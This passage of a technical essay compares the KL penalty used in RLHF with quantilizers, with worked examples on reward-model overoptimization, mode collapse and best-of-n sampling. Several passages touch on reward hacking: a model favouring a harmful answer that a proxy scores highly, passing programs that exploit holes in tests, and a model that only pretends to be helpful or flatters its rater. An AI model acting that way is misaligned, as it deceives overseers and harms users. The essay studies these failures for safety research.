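The reasons for trusting that distribution differ, however. Taylor's bound is useful if actions in the base distribution seldom do much harm, even when the proxy reward misjudges them. Ziegler and colleagues trusted the reward model near the reference model because it had learned from people's judgments of the reference model's answers. Their argument is about the accuracy of the score rather than the safety of the answers, and they did not prove a limit on harm.

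This difference allows another remedy, which is not available in Taylor's argument. If the reward model is accurate only near the answers people have judged, researchers can collect judgments of new answers as the language model changes. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some runs, retraining the reward model 19 times. For cheerful writing, the new judgments made no difference. Labelers preferred the resulting model exactly half the time over one whose reward model was trained only on judgments of the reference model's answers. For summaries, the researchers found the new judgments important.

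Stiennon and colleagues kept the KL penalty for two of its three purposes, to stop the model from settling on a single kind of answer and to prevent outputs too different from those the reward model had seen in training. Their reference model had already learned to summarize Reddit posts from human examples, so they had less need for the penalty to keep the text on topic.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested the effect of weakening the penalty by training models with a range of values of β against an early version of its reward model. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' actual preferences. This supports the view that the reward model is reliable only within a limited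 range. Using a penalty doesn't tell the designer where that range ends, and the designer of a quantilizer has the same difficulty in choosing q.

In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gave only one purpose for the penalty, which was to reduce overoptimization of the reward model. That reason appears in all three OpenAI papers, and it is the one closest to Taylor's. The reference model was also closer to Taylor's picture of a trusted human source than in the earlier papers, because it was a version of GPT-3 trained on answers written by hired labelers.

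Even with the penalty, the trained models became worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers greatly reduced these declines by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. The penalty was not enough, probably partly because it measures drift only on the prompts used in training, which came from OpenAI's customers. A model can stay close to its reference model on those prompts and still change on other tasks.

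### Did the penalty descend from the quantilizer?

Todorov's paper appeared eight years before Taylor's, so KL control cannot have come from the quantilizer. Taylor could still have influenced the later decision to use KL control with language models, but the published papers contain no evidence of this. Ziegler and colleagues credit both Jaques papers for the KL constraint, and Stiennon and colleagues credit the one on chatbots. The 2022 paper describes its method as following those of Ziegler and Stiennon. Lambert's brief history of the penalty also begins with dialogue agents.

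*Sequence Tutor*, Ziegler and colleagues, and Stiennon and colleagues cite no work by Taylor. This is most informative for Ziegler and colleagues, who end with a discussion of AI safety and cite several proposals for supervising advanced systems. They evidently knew the safety literature and had a natural place to mention quantilizers. But researchers do not cite everything that has influenced them, so an indirect influence is still possible.

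The one documented link between the two lines of work is a comment on a 2015 online post in which Taylor explained why quantilizers are optimal under the cost bound. The commenter, apparently Paul Christiano, suggested how to train a quantilizer. Christiano was later the corresponding author of the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, led the team behind Stiennon's paper and co-wrote the 2022 paper.

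The commenter worried that nobody could apply Taylor's condition directly, because it covers every possible cost function and a designer who does not know the true costs cannot train a system to avoid them. The commenter proposed considering only costs that a program can learn and compute efficiently. A designer could then train a cost function alongside a quantilizer, with the cost function trained to find ways in which the quantilizer does more harm than the base distribution. The commenter thought this would resemble existing methods of learning from demonstrations.

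Someone replied that when q is not too small, a system can draw many actions from the base distribution and evaluate them. They also suggested a game in which a second system bets on whether an action came from the AI or from the base distribution. The commenter confirmed that this was the idea and said it was meant for cases where q is so small that the AI has to search for good actions. The commenter added that the game would protect only against learnable costs.

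The betting game and the KL penalty are both ways to train a system to score well without departing too far from a base distribution. Language models don't need the bettor, because a program can calculate the probability ratio directly. But the exchange did not mention KL divergence, and the game sets a different limit. If the odds are fixed at 1/q, the bettor can profit only from actions whose probability ratio exceeds 1/q, so the game approximates Taylor's cap on the ratio rather than a limit on the average log ratio.

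If the commenter was Christiano, he had thought about training quantilizers four years before he helped bring the KL penalty to language models. This makes an influence plausible, but it is not evidence that the quantilizer prompted the penalty. The two Jaques papers had already supplied the objective, its per-token form and a warning about imperfect rewards before Ziegler and colleagues wrote their paper. Researchers could also reach similar ideas without knowing Taylor's work, as Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch did when they rediscovered quantilization in 2017.

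## The KL penalty read as Bayesian inference

The papers that brought the KL penalty to language models justified it by the failures it prevented. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) instead derived it from Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with a probability for each possibility (the prior) and revises it in light of evidence to get the posterior. They showed that training with a KL penalty approximates a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

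### Distribution collapse

Without the KL penalty, training only maximizes the average reward. If one answer has the highest reward, the best policy is to give that answer every time. In the quantilizer example with four answers, the trained model would always give D, the bad answer with the top score. Korbak and colleagues call this loss of variety "distribution collapse".

A model can collapse onto a single answer even when several answers tie for the highest reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers rewards that depend only on whether an answer passes a check. Under such a reward, a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same average reward as a model that gives all the correct answers in their original proportions.

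Korbak and colleagues distinguish collapse from errors in the reward. They argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that writes only the best text. They cite studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing reward made the output less fluent or less varied. But no study has a perfect reward, so this evidence does not settle whether collapse onto a truly best answer would do harm.

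Korbak and colleagues argue that the full distribution is useful even for a task such as translation, where a user may want just one answer. It indicates how uncertain the model is, and in larger models this estimate tends to be accurate. Methods that draw on the whole distribution can also improve on the single most probable output, which is often poor. One such method samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common conclusion.

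### The tilted distribution

With the penalty, training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π, π0).

The policy with the highest J has a simple formula. It is the tilted distribution,

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

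r(y) = β · [ln π*(y) − ln π0(y) + ln Z].

Putting this into J makes the terms with π0 cancel and leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum. Dymetman gives essentially the same proof and assumes that the reward has an upper limit, which guarantees that Z is finite.

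For the four answers and a β of 1.79, the calculation runs as follows.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.874 | 16.0% |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 3.06 | 0.917 | 16.7% |
| C | 0.19 | 3 | 5.34 | 1.015 | 18.5% |
| D | 0.01 | 10 | 266.8 | 2.668 | 48.7% |

The products sum to Z = 5.475, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. At this β, the tilted distribution is 1.61 nats from the base distribution, the same distance as the 0.2-quantilizer.

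The objective J is 3.04 for the tilted distribution and 1.77 for the unchanged reference model. A model that always gave D would have a reward of 10 and a penalty of 8.24, so its J would be 1.76. The penalty therefore makes complete collapse slightly worse than no training. As the penalty weakens, the tilted distribution gives D more often, from 2.3% of the time at β = 10 to 96.8% at β = 1.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

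Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true. It then rescales the products to add up to 1. The tilted distribution has this form, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

A likelihood is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Korbak and colleagues therefore assume in their derivation that the reward is never positive. This assumption loses little generality, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. They then imagine a yes-or-no observation about each text, where the probability of a yes is exp(r) when β is 1. For example, if r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

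Subtracting 10 from each score makes the four answers fit this picture. A filter would then accept D every time, C 2.0% of the time, B 1.1% and A 0.7%. If the reference model keeps writing answers and the filter screens each one, the accepted answers follow the tilted distribution exactly. The filter accepts about one answer in 49. The reference model seldom writes D, but the filter always accepts it, so D makes up almost half of the accepted answers.

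Nobody can compute such a posterior directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Statisticians often handle this problem with variational inference, which searches a manageable family of distributions for the one with the lowest KL divergence from the posterior. The last equation for J shows that training with a KL penalty does the same thing, because any increase in J decreases KL(π, π*). The penalty itself is a different divergence, which measures the distance to the reference model.

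A program can still treat the penalty as part of the reward and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the total. Korbak (2024) restates the argument in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* and objects that this total is not a standard reward. It depends on the probability the model currently assigns to the answer, so it changes as the model learns.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

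In the Bayesian reading, fine-tuning has two steps. The developer first chooses a target distribution that describes how the model should behave, then finds a way to sample from it or something close to it. Korbak and colleagues call these steps modeling and inference.

A developer can also choose a target without exponentiating a reward. If a chatbot must never curse, the developer can set the probability of every text with a curse to zero and scale up the rest. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, so the target stays as fluent and varied as the original model. A quantilizer's policy has the same form, but the condition is that the text ranks in the top fraction q.

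The second step can also be done without training, by sampling from the original model until it produces an acceptable text. This filtering is slow when few texts pass, but it can have the same target distribution as fine-tuning.

Separating the steps helps diagnose failures. A model may behave badly because the target is wrong or because training did not reach it. The 48.7% chance of answer D comes from a wrong target, so a better training algorithm would only reproduce it more exactly.

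### Matching a target without reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues then argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their main evidence is Generative Distributional Control (GDC), a method that Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman published in 2021. GDC also defines a target distribution, but it minimizes KL(π*, π), which averages over texts from the target rather than from the trained model. This objective cannot be written as an average reward for the model's own texts, as reinforcement learning requires. Korbak and colleagues report that GDC nevertheless gets results comparable to those of training with a KL penalty.

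They conclude that the KL penalty works because it gives the model a target distribution to match. Reward maximization fails without a target to match, and matching a target succeeds without reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a model needs some pull toward a distribution, but it does not show that the tilted distribution is the best target. Reinforcement learning is still useful, since Korbak's thesis borrows a technique from it to reduce the noise in training by distribution matching.

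### Collapse despite the penalty

In theory, the KL penalty prevents collapse because the tilted distribution still gives some probability to every answer the reference model might give. In practice, trained models often lose much more variety than the theory predicts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, take this lost variety as a sign that real training departs from the Bayesian ideal, perhaps also in other ways that matter more.

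One cause is the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the target divides its probability equally between two correct solutions and the trained model writes only the first. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when averaged over the model's answers, but infinite when averaged over the target's, because the model never writes the second solution. Training with a KL penalty uses the average over the model's answers, so a model that cannot match the target exactly may drop whole groups of good answers and incur only a modest penalty.

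Dymetman shows how this can happen with pass-or-fail rewards. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the reference model conditioned on passing, which keeps correct answers in their original proportions. But a real model may be unable to represent that distribution. In the example, three of five possible outputs are correct, and the ideal proportions among them are 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate model is correct 93% of the time and keeps these proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Once β falls below about 0.064, the second model scores better on the training objective. Lowering β therefore brings the theoretical optimum closer to a varied mix of correct answers, but it pushes a model that can't represent that optimum toward a few outputs.

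Raising β does not fully solve the problem either. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence from the reference model in both directions. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the divergence averaged over the trained model's answers, but the divergence averaged over the reference model's answers fell much more slowly. The trained model therefore still gave too little probability to some answers that the reference model would give.

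According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward pushes the model toward collapse, and the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the penalty preserves variety if the original model is reasonably capable, but somewhat lowers accuracy on the training tasks. Minimizing the divergence in GDC's direction would directly penalize the model for dropping answers, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls this intractable in its exact form. Its method instead compares the model with a target distribution over each small group of answers the model has just written.

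But the usual direction has an advantage. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning, which averages over the target's texts, can take probability away from what the model had already learned in order to cover the new examples. Reinforcement learning can shift the model toward a new task while leaving that earlier learning largely intact. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that some collapse may be good for safety, because pretrained models spread their probability so widely that they sometimes produce text no human would write.

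### The dispute over staying close

The Bayesian argument also appeared as a forum post, and several readers disputed it in the comments. One of them, apparently Paul Christiano, accepted the distinction between modeling and inference but thought that training should usually end with a model that does not randomize. He argued that the best action is not random, so a model should give whichever output looks best given its beliefs, and that a developer who wants ten different answers should reward difference directly. He considered closeness to the original distribution more of a hack, useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. The second benefit is similar to the OpenAI papers' reason for the penalty.

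The post's author replied that text from the web may already reflect human preferences fairly well. If so, the reward only has to adjust that distribution, and the reward model has to be accurate only on similar text. In any case, a good Bayesian would not trust a reward model blindly.

In response to the point about best actions, others argued that someone who needs the shortest path through a maze gains nothing from a model that spreads its probability over several paths. They added that when a model uses a search engine or holds a long conversation, its actions affect its later steps, and reinforcement learning is meant for such problems. The author replied that the answer depends on whether people want a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

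A quantilizer randomizes its choices to limit hidden harm. The claim that the best action is never random is therefore most convincing when the agent has good reason to trust its own ranking of actions.

Jacob Hilton doubted that the choice of theory makes much practical difference while training changes the model only slightly. He expected any method to work if it raises the reward and controls how much the policy changes. He thought that, with suitable settings, developers could drop the KL penalty because PPO already limits the change at each step. The author found this plausible but described such limits as implicit KL penalties. Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that having some limit on drift matters more than the limit's exact form, although they do not think the formal Bayesian result covers implicit limits.

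Hilton added that much heavier optimization would raise the question of how a model should explore, and that reinforcement learning theory may help more with that question. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* found that a popular way of treating reinforcement learning as inference can perform poorly even in very basic problems that require exploration. This is a reason not to extend the Bayesian reading to every agent that learns by trial and error, but it does not undermine the formula for the tilted distribution, which takes the reward as given.

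### Fine-tuning as conditioning a predictor

Another reply to Christiano's comment argued that staying close to the pretrained model is important in its own right, a position that Hubinger and colleagues develop at length. They think of a pretrained model as a predictor of text. Conditioning the predictor means asking which text would follow if some further fact were true. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a conditioned predictor rather than an agent that pursues a goal. If Korbak's result holds in practice, a KL penalty helps make the hypothesis true. The value of β then sets the size of the update, and training without a penalty treats the reward as absolute truth.

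The disagreement with Christiano is largely about how good human feedback can become. If people can eventually reward exactly what they want, such as true answers to complex questions, the original distribution has little further use. But according to the reply, feedback on such questions may never be reliable, in which case staying close to existing text protects against optimizing for bad feedback.

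Even if the hypothesis is true, a developer may not know which condition the training has imposed. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model rewarded for helpfulness might end up predicting the words of a very helpful AI or those of an AI that pretends to be helpful, and both would score well. The condition is clear when the model gets a reward of 1 for a simulated camera image that contains a cat, but unclear when it is rewarded for images that people find beautiful, because it could aim at beauty or at flattering the rater. To make the condition clearer, they suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward.

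### No mention of quantilizers, and no bound on harm

Korbak and colleagues trace their view to control as inference, a framework that treats decisions as probabilistic inference, and cite a 2018 survey by Sergey Levine. They do not mention quantilizers or cite Taylor. Hubinger and colleagues liken quantilization to asking a decision transformer for a moderately high reward rather than the highest possible one. A user can do this because decision transformers predict a reward before writing the output that earns it. Hubinger and colleagues do not make the same comparison for the KL penalty.

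Bayes's rule is the right way to combine a prior with a likelihood, but it doesn't show that either can be trusted. The reference model, which serves as the prior, assigns probabilities to texts based on how often it would write them, not how safe they are. The likelihood depends on the reward model, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit a reward model's errors. They also say that their account gives developers little help with settings such as β. The account does not yet explain why the average reward in one set of RLHF experiments grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

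The choice of β affects how literally one can take the word "evidence". For a reward model trained on comparisons, exp(r(y) − r(y′)) is the predicted odds that people prefer y to y′. At β = 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the relative probability of two answers by these odds. At β = 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used, it multiplies by the odds raised to the 20th power. A Bayesian would update this much after 20 independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio equal to those odds. Here all 20 factors come from the same reward model, so any error in r(y) − r(y′) is also multiplied by 20.

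The derivation sets no general limit on harm. If answer D again does 20 points of harm, the average harm rises from 0.2 points under the reference model to 9.7 under the tilted distribution, even though the Bayesian update is exact. Hubinger and colleagues recommend rewards with a limited range because they limit how far the update can go. With such a reward, no answer's probability ratio can exceed exp(range/β). If β is as small as 0.05, this limit is too loose to give much protection, even for a range of one point.

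## How close a KL-penalized model and best-of-n come to a quantilizer

### All-or-nothing and graded evidence

A quantilizer also performs a Bayesian update. If no answer straddles the cutoff, sampling from the top fraction q means conditioning the base distribution on a score at or above the cutoff. The likelihood is 1 for answers that reach the cutoff and 0 for the rest. For the tilted distribution, the likelihood is exp(r/β), which keeps growing with the score.

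Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, extends Taylor's cost bound to every update of this kind. Let L(a) be the likelihood of action a, and define

q = Σ π0(a) · L(a) / max L.

The update gives each action a probability of π0(a) · L(a) divided by the sum of these products. Since L(a) is at most max L, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The cost bound follows from this cap, as it did for the quantilizer. With an all-or-nothing likelihood, max L is 1, and q is the share of the base distribution that reaches the cutoff.

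For answers A to D and a β of 1.79, the sum is 5.475 and the largest likelihood is 266.8, so q is 0.0205 and the cap is 48.7. The tilted distribution therefore has a cost bound in this example, but it is much looser than the bound for the 0.2-quantilizer, which has the same KL divergence and a cap of 5. The designer of a quantilizer also chooses the cap directly, whereas the cap of a tilted distribution depends on the highest score any possible answer can get, which nobody knows for a real language model.

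### A limit on every ratio and a limit on the average

The quantilizer and the tilted distribution each earn the highest average proxy reward possible under a different limit. For the quantilizer, the limit is that no probability ratio exceeds 1/q. For the tilted distribution, it is a limit on KL divergence, as Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They use a fixed limit instead of a penalty, and β is set so that the tilted distribution's KL divergence equals that limit.

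The table compares the 0.2-quantilizer with two tilted distributions, one with the same KL divergence and one with the same largest ratio. The last column again assumes that D does 20 points of harm and the other answers do none.

| Policy | Chance of D | Largest ratio | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Proxy reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2-quantilizer | 5.0% | 5.0 | 1.61 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
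| Tilted, β = 1.79 | 48.7% | 48.7 | 1.61 | 5.92 | −3.82 |
| Tilted, β = 5 | 5.0% | 5.0 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 1.22 |

At equal KL divergence, the tilted distribution has a much higher proxy reward than the quantilizer, but all of the gain comes from D. C, the best of the harmless answers, is slightly less likely than under the reference model. Raising β to 5 lowers D's probability to 5%, but the tilted distribution then barely differs from the reference model and misses most of the improvement that the quantilizer achieves.

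A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the answers, while the tilted distribution also depends on the size of the scores. If D scored 1,000 instead of 10, the quantilizer would still give it 5% of the time, but the tilted distribution would give it almost always, even at β = 5. Using only the ranking protects against a reward model that assigns absurdly high scores to a few odd answers, but it discards information when a high-scoring answer really is much better than the rest.

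Taylor placed both methods in one family in 2016. Posting as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor considered an agent that maximizes its average score minus γ times the Rényi divergence from a base distribution. For an order α, this divergence is

D_α(π, π0) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π(a) · (π(a)/π0(a))^(α−1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence, and the best policy is the tilted distribution. As α grows without limit, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and the best policy is a quantilizer whose q depends on γ, the scores and the base distribution. Values of α between these limits give policies between the tilted distribution and the quantilizer.

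A penalty on the largest ratio is less convenient than a cap, because for some values of q there may be no penalty weight that produces the q-quantilizer. In the example, the penalized scores are 3.35 − 1.61γ for the 0.2-quantilizer, 10 − 4.61γ for always giving D, and 1.77 for the unchanged base distribution. Always giving D is best when γ is below about 1.79, and the base distribution is best when γ is larger. No γ makes the 0.2-quantilizer the best choice, so a designer who wants it must impose the cap directly. A KL penalty doesn't have this problem, because a suitable β exists for every attainable limit on the KL divergence.

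Taylor's 2016 post also describes a problem that no choice of α removes. Suppose an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person would, and its imitation of human solvers usually fails. A quantilizer based on that imitation will seldom solve a puzzle unless its cap is very loose. A policy with a lower α may solve it, but perhaps by making some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than the imitation did. Nothing then ensures that it solves the puzzle as a person would.

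### The worst case behind each method

In the comments on Gillen's post, a reader pointed out that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst case, and that this includes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A short calculation shows what the worst case is. Let an adversary choose a hidden cost c(y) for each answer, positive or negative, subject to the condition

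Σ π0(y) · exp(c(y)/β) ≤ 1.

The most damaging choice against a policy π is c(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π0(y)), which assigns the most harm to the outputs whose probability π has raised most relative to π0. It uses the whole budget, and the average harm under π is β · KL(π, π0). The training objective J(π) is therefore the worst-case average true reward of π against this adversary.

Taylor's adversary has a different budget and may choose any non-negative costs whose plain average under the base distribution stays within a limit. The difference is largest for rare answers. Twenty points of harm in D add 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to Taylor's average. At β = 1.79, the same harm adds 0.01 × exp(20/1.79), or about 712, to the sum for the KL penalty's adversary, which may not exceed 1. The KL penalty therefore suits a designer who believes that large hidden harms are exponentially rare among the reference model's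 answers, while someone who knows only the average harm needs the ratio cap. The reader concluded that what matters is which method's worst case resembles the problem people want to solve.

Gillen starts from a limit on the proxy's average error over ordinary actions, which a designer might be able to estimate. People label the value of some of these actions, and the designer sets the limit using labels held back from training. Selecting actions with a quantilizer can multiply this limit by at most 1/q. Gillen then looks for the policy whose worst-case value is highest across all true utility functions that fit the limit, so that q is calculated instead of chosen arbitrarily.

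According to Gillen, the solution is always a quantilizer if the measured quantity is the average distance between the proxy and the true value. The post itself uses a proxy that gives a range of possible values for each action, and measures how much probability the proxy assigns to the true value. With that measure, the best policy sometimes drops the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too noisy.

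### Pass-or-fail rewards

The difference between the two methods disappears when the reward has only two values. Suppose a program gives an answer 1 point if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, and the reference model passes with probability p. In the tilted distribution, every passing answer then has the same probability ratio,

exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β)).

As β approaches zero, this ratio rises to 1/p and the probability of a failing answer falls to zero. The limit, which Dymetman describes, is the reference model conditioned on passing. This is also a quantilizer with q = p.

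The match in fact holds at every β. A quantilizer with q above p keeps all the passing answers and fills the rest of its slice with failing ones. If it treats the failing answers evenly, since they are tied, it is identical to the tilted distribution when

q = p + (1 − p) · exp(−1/β).

For p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, q is 0.31 and the model passes 65% of the time. At β = 0.05, q equals 0.2 to eight decimal places.

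So a model trained to the exact optimum for such a reward has Taylor's guarantee, with a factor of at most 1/p. But at low β, the difficulty of the task determines q, rather than the designer. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the cap for that problem is close to 1,000. The guarantee also doesn't separate good passing answers from bad ones. If half of the reference model's passing programs exploit a hole in the tests, half of the trained model's passing programs will too.

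Preserving these proportions can disappoint a developer who wants variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all verified answers, make the target distribution itself collapse. If the reference model writes one correct proof 99 times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the tilted distribution keeps that ratio, however small β is. A quantilizer also keeps it.

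A developer can use the match to turn KL-penalized training into quantilization by changing the reward and leaving the KL penalty as it is. Gillen suggests using the logarithm of a likelihood as the reward, where the likelihood is 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, training would need a smooth approximation. In the example, the developer could give C and D a reward of 1, and A and B a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the optimum is the 0.2-quantilizer to within rounding, and D gets 5%. With the original scores and the same β, D would get almost 100%. To apply this to language models, the developer needs a fast way to compute the likelihood for each answer, and Gillen had not found one.

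### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It leaves the language model untrained, and its ratio cap is easy to derive. The method can return an answer only if it has drawn it, and the chance that a given answer y appears among n draws is at most n · π0(y). Writing πₙ for the resulting policy,

πₙ(y) ≤ n · π0(y).

Taylor's cost bound therefore holds with n in place of 1/q. For example, best-of-5 has at most five times the expected cost of its reference model, however inaccurate the reward model is.

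Best-of-5 returns C when at least one of the five draws is C and none ranks above it. The exact probability is 0.99⁵ − 0.8⁵, or about 62.3%.

| Answer | Base distribution | 0.2-quantilizer | Best-of-5 | Probability ratio, best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 3.1% | 0.06 |
| B | 30% | 0% | 29.6% | 0.99 |
| C | 19% | 95% | 62.3% | 3.28 |
| D | 1% | 5% | 4.9% | 4.90 |

The average proxy reward is 2.98 for best-of-5 and 3.35 for the quantilizer, while their average costs are almost equal at 0.98 and 1.00. Best-of-5 gets less reward because about 33% of the time none of its five answers is in the top fifth. As n grows, the chance that best-of-n returns something outside the top 1/n of the distribution approaches 37%.

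Its KL divergence is also lower. To calculate it, give each answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its rank under the reference model, and assume that draws never tie. The percentile of the best draw has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the probability ratio at that percentile. Under this density, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL(πₙ, π0) = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 5, the formula gives a divergence of 0.81 nats, about half of the quantilizer's 1.61. In the example, the same answer often comes up more than once, which reduces the divergence to 0.73 nats. Best-of-n moves away from the reference model slowly as n grows, so matching the 10 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues' cheerful model settled would take about 60,000 draws for every answer.

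Despite its simplicity, best-of-n often matches or beats trained models at the same KL divergence, and Yang and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason. They first proved that any policy that stays within a KL limit and earns almost as much reward as the tilted distribution must be close to that distribution in KL divergence. They then showed that when ln n equals the KL limit, best-of-n earns asymptotically the same average reward as the tilted distribution as texts get longer. In one example, where a model writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of three, the best of about three draws has almost the same average mix of tokens as the tilted distribution.

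The second proof makes the strong assumptions that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum of bounded per-token rewards. Scores then change gradually from text to text, so no single odd answer can score far above the rest, as D does. At 0.73 nats, the tilted distribution gives D 27% of the time and has an average proxy reward of 4.17, while best-of-5 gives D 4.9% of the time and averages 2.98. Best-of-n, like a quantilizer, uses only the ranking of the answers, so the size of D's lead does not affect how often it is chosen.

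The cap of n applies to any method that draws n answers and returns one of them, however it chooses. A soft version of best-of-n chooses among the draws at random, with weights proportional to exp(r/β). It approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, but for any fixed n it keeps the cap, which the KL penalty does not impose. With five draws and β = 1.79, soft best-of-n returns D about 4.7% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the full tilted distribution.

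Another variant draws m answers and returns one at random from the best k. The probability of returning y is the expected number of its copies among the best k, divided by k. That expected number is at most m · π0(y), the expected number of copies among all m draws, so the cap is m/k. Picking from the best 20 of 100 has the same cap as best-of-5, but its average proxy reward is 3.27, much closer to the quantilizer's 3.35, because chance affects a larger sample less.

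### Building a quantilizer from a language model

Picking from the best k of m draws is a practical approximation to a quantilizer. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, describes another way to build one. The developer starts with a language model that seems safe, draws many answers, scores them with a reward model and finds the cutoff score for the top fraction q. The system then draws new answers until one exceeds the cutoff, and returns it. This second step, called rejection sampling, takes 1/q draws on average. The commenter considers best-of-n simpler and almost as good.

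The cutoff is only an estimate, and the actual cap is 1 divided by the share of answers that score above that cutoff. With 1,000 test draws and q = 0.1, about 100 scores lie above the cutoff, and the actual share will usually be within two percentage points of the intended one. With q = 0.001, the estimate depends on the single best score. The developer also needs a separate cutoff for each prompt. A common cutoff would accept most answers to easy prompts and almost none to hard ones, so the cap would be loosest on the hard prompts. Picking from the best k of m avoids both problems, because its cap is exactly m/k for every prompt.

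Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that such sampling is worth the computing power. Halving q doubles the number of draws but adds only one bit of selection, so a thousand draws give about ten bits. Jermyn thinks the computing power would probably be better used to train larger models for longer. Jermyn also sees little gain in safety over the underlying model. A single draw is as safe as that model and no more capable, while further draws add capability by favoring outputs the model seldom produces, which also weakens the safety guarantee.

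A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a generative model, but not safer than the generative model itself. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the filtered answers to avoid repeated sampling. Like Carey's networks, however, the second model would only approximate a quantilizer and could exceed the cap.

KL-penalized training has a similar weakness, because the formula for the tilted distribution describes the optimum, which training may not reach. The commenter who described rejection sampling notes that PPO has trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the formula to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model, but it can also miss the optimum.

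In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons between the first and second answers, one favoring each, and none involving the third. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities the model gives the first two answers. A model can therefore minimize the loss while giving almost all its probability to the third answer, even if the reference model almost never produces that answer. Best-of-n cannot do this, because its cap on each answer's probability follows from the sampling procedure and does not depend on successful training.

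### Who linked the penalty to quantilizers

Taylor appears to have been the first to connect the two methods, in the post of April 6, 2016, three years before Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to pretrained language models. The post explained how to estimate the objective from samples, by averaging the score minus the log ratio of the two probabilities. Apart from the weight β, the OpenAI papers use the same quantity as the reward in training. Taylor also passed on a suggestion from someone named Patrick that the base distribution could be a trained model of what humans would do. The post makes it more plausible that Taylor's work influenced the later penalty, but it is not evidence that it did.

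Some later comparisons with quantilizers concern prompting or sampling instead of the KL penalty. Ryan Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, wrote that models such as GPT-3 can be viewed as quantilizers because they generate human-like text. Prompting a model means conditioning human text on the prompt, and q is the probability that a human would write that prompt, so the guarantees are very weak. If the prompt would appear once in a trillion texts, conditioning can make the texts that contain it a trillion times as likely. Jermyn discusses drawing several answers from a generative model and keeping the best.

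In a post of January 2, 2023, Gillen made the connection to KL-penalized training explicit by showing that an objective with a KL term can have a quantilizer as its optimum. Gillen credits Linda Linsefors, Sam Marks, Charlie Steiner and a user called tailcalled with earlier remarks that fine-tuned and conditioned models resemble restrained optimizers of this kind. Like Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch earlier, Gillen arrived at part of Taylor's theory independently, and found Taylor's very similar proof about choosing q only a few days before posting.

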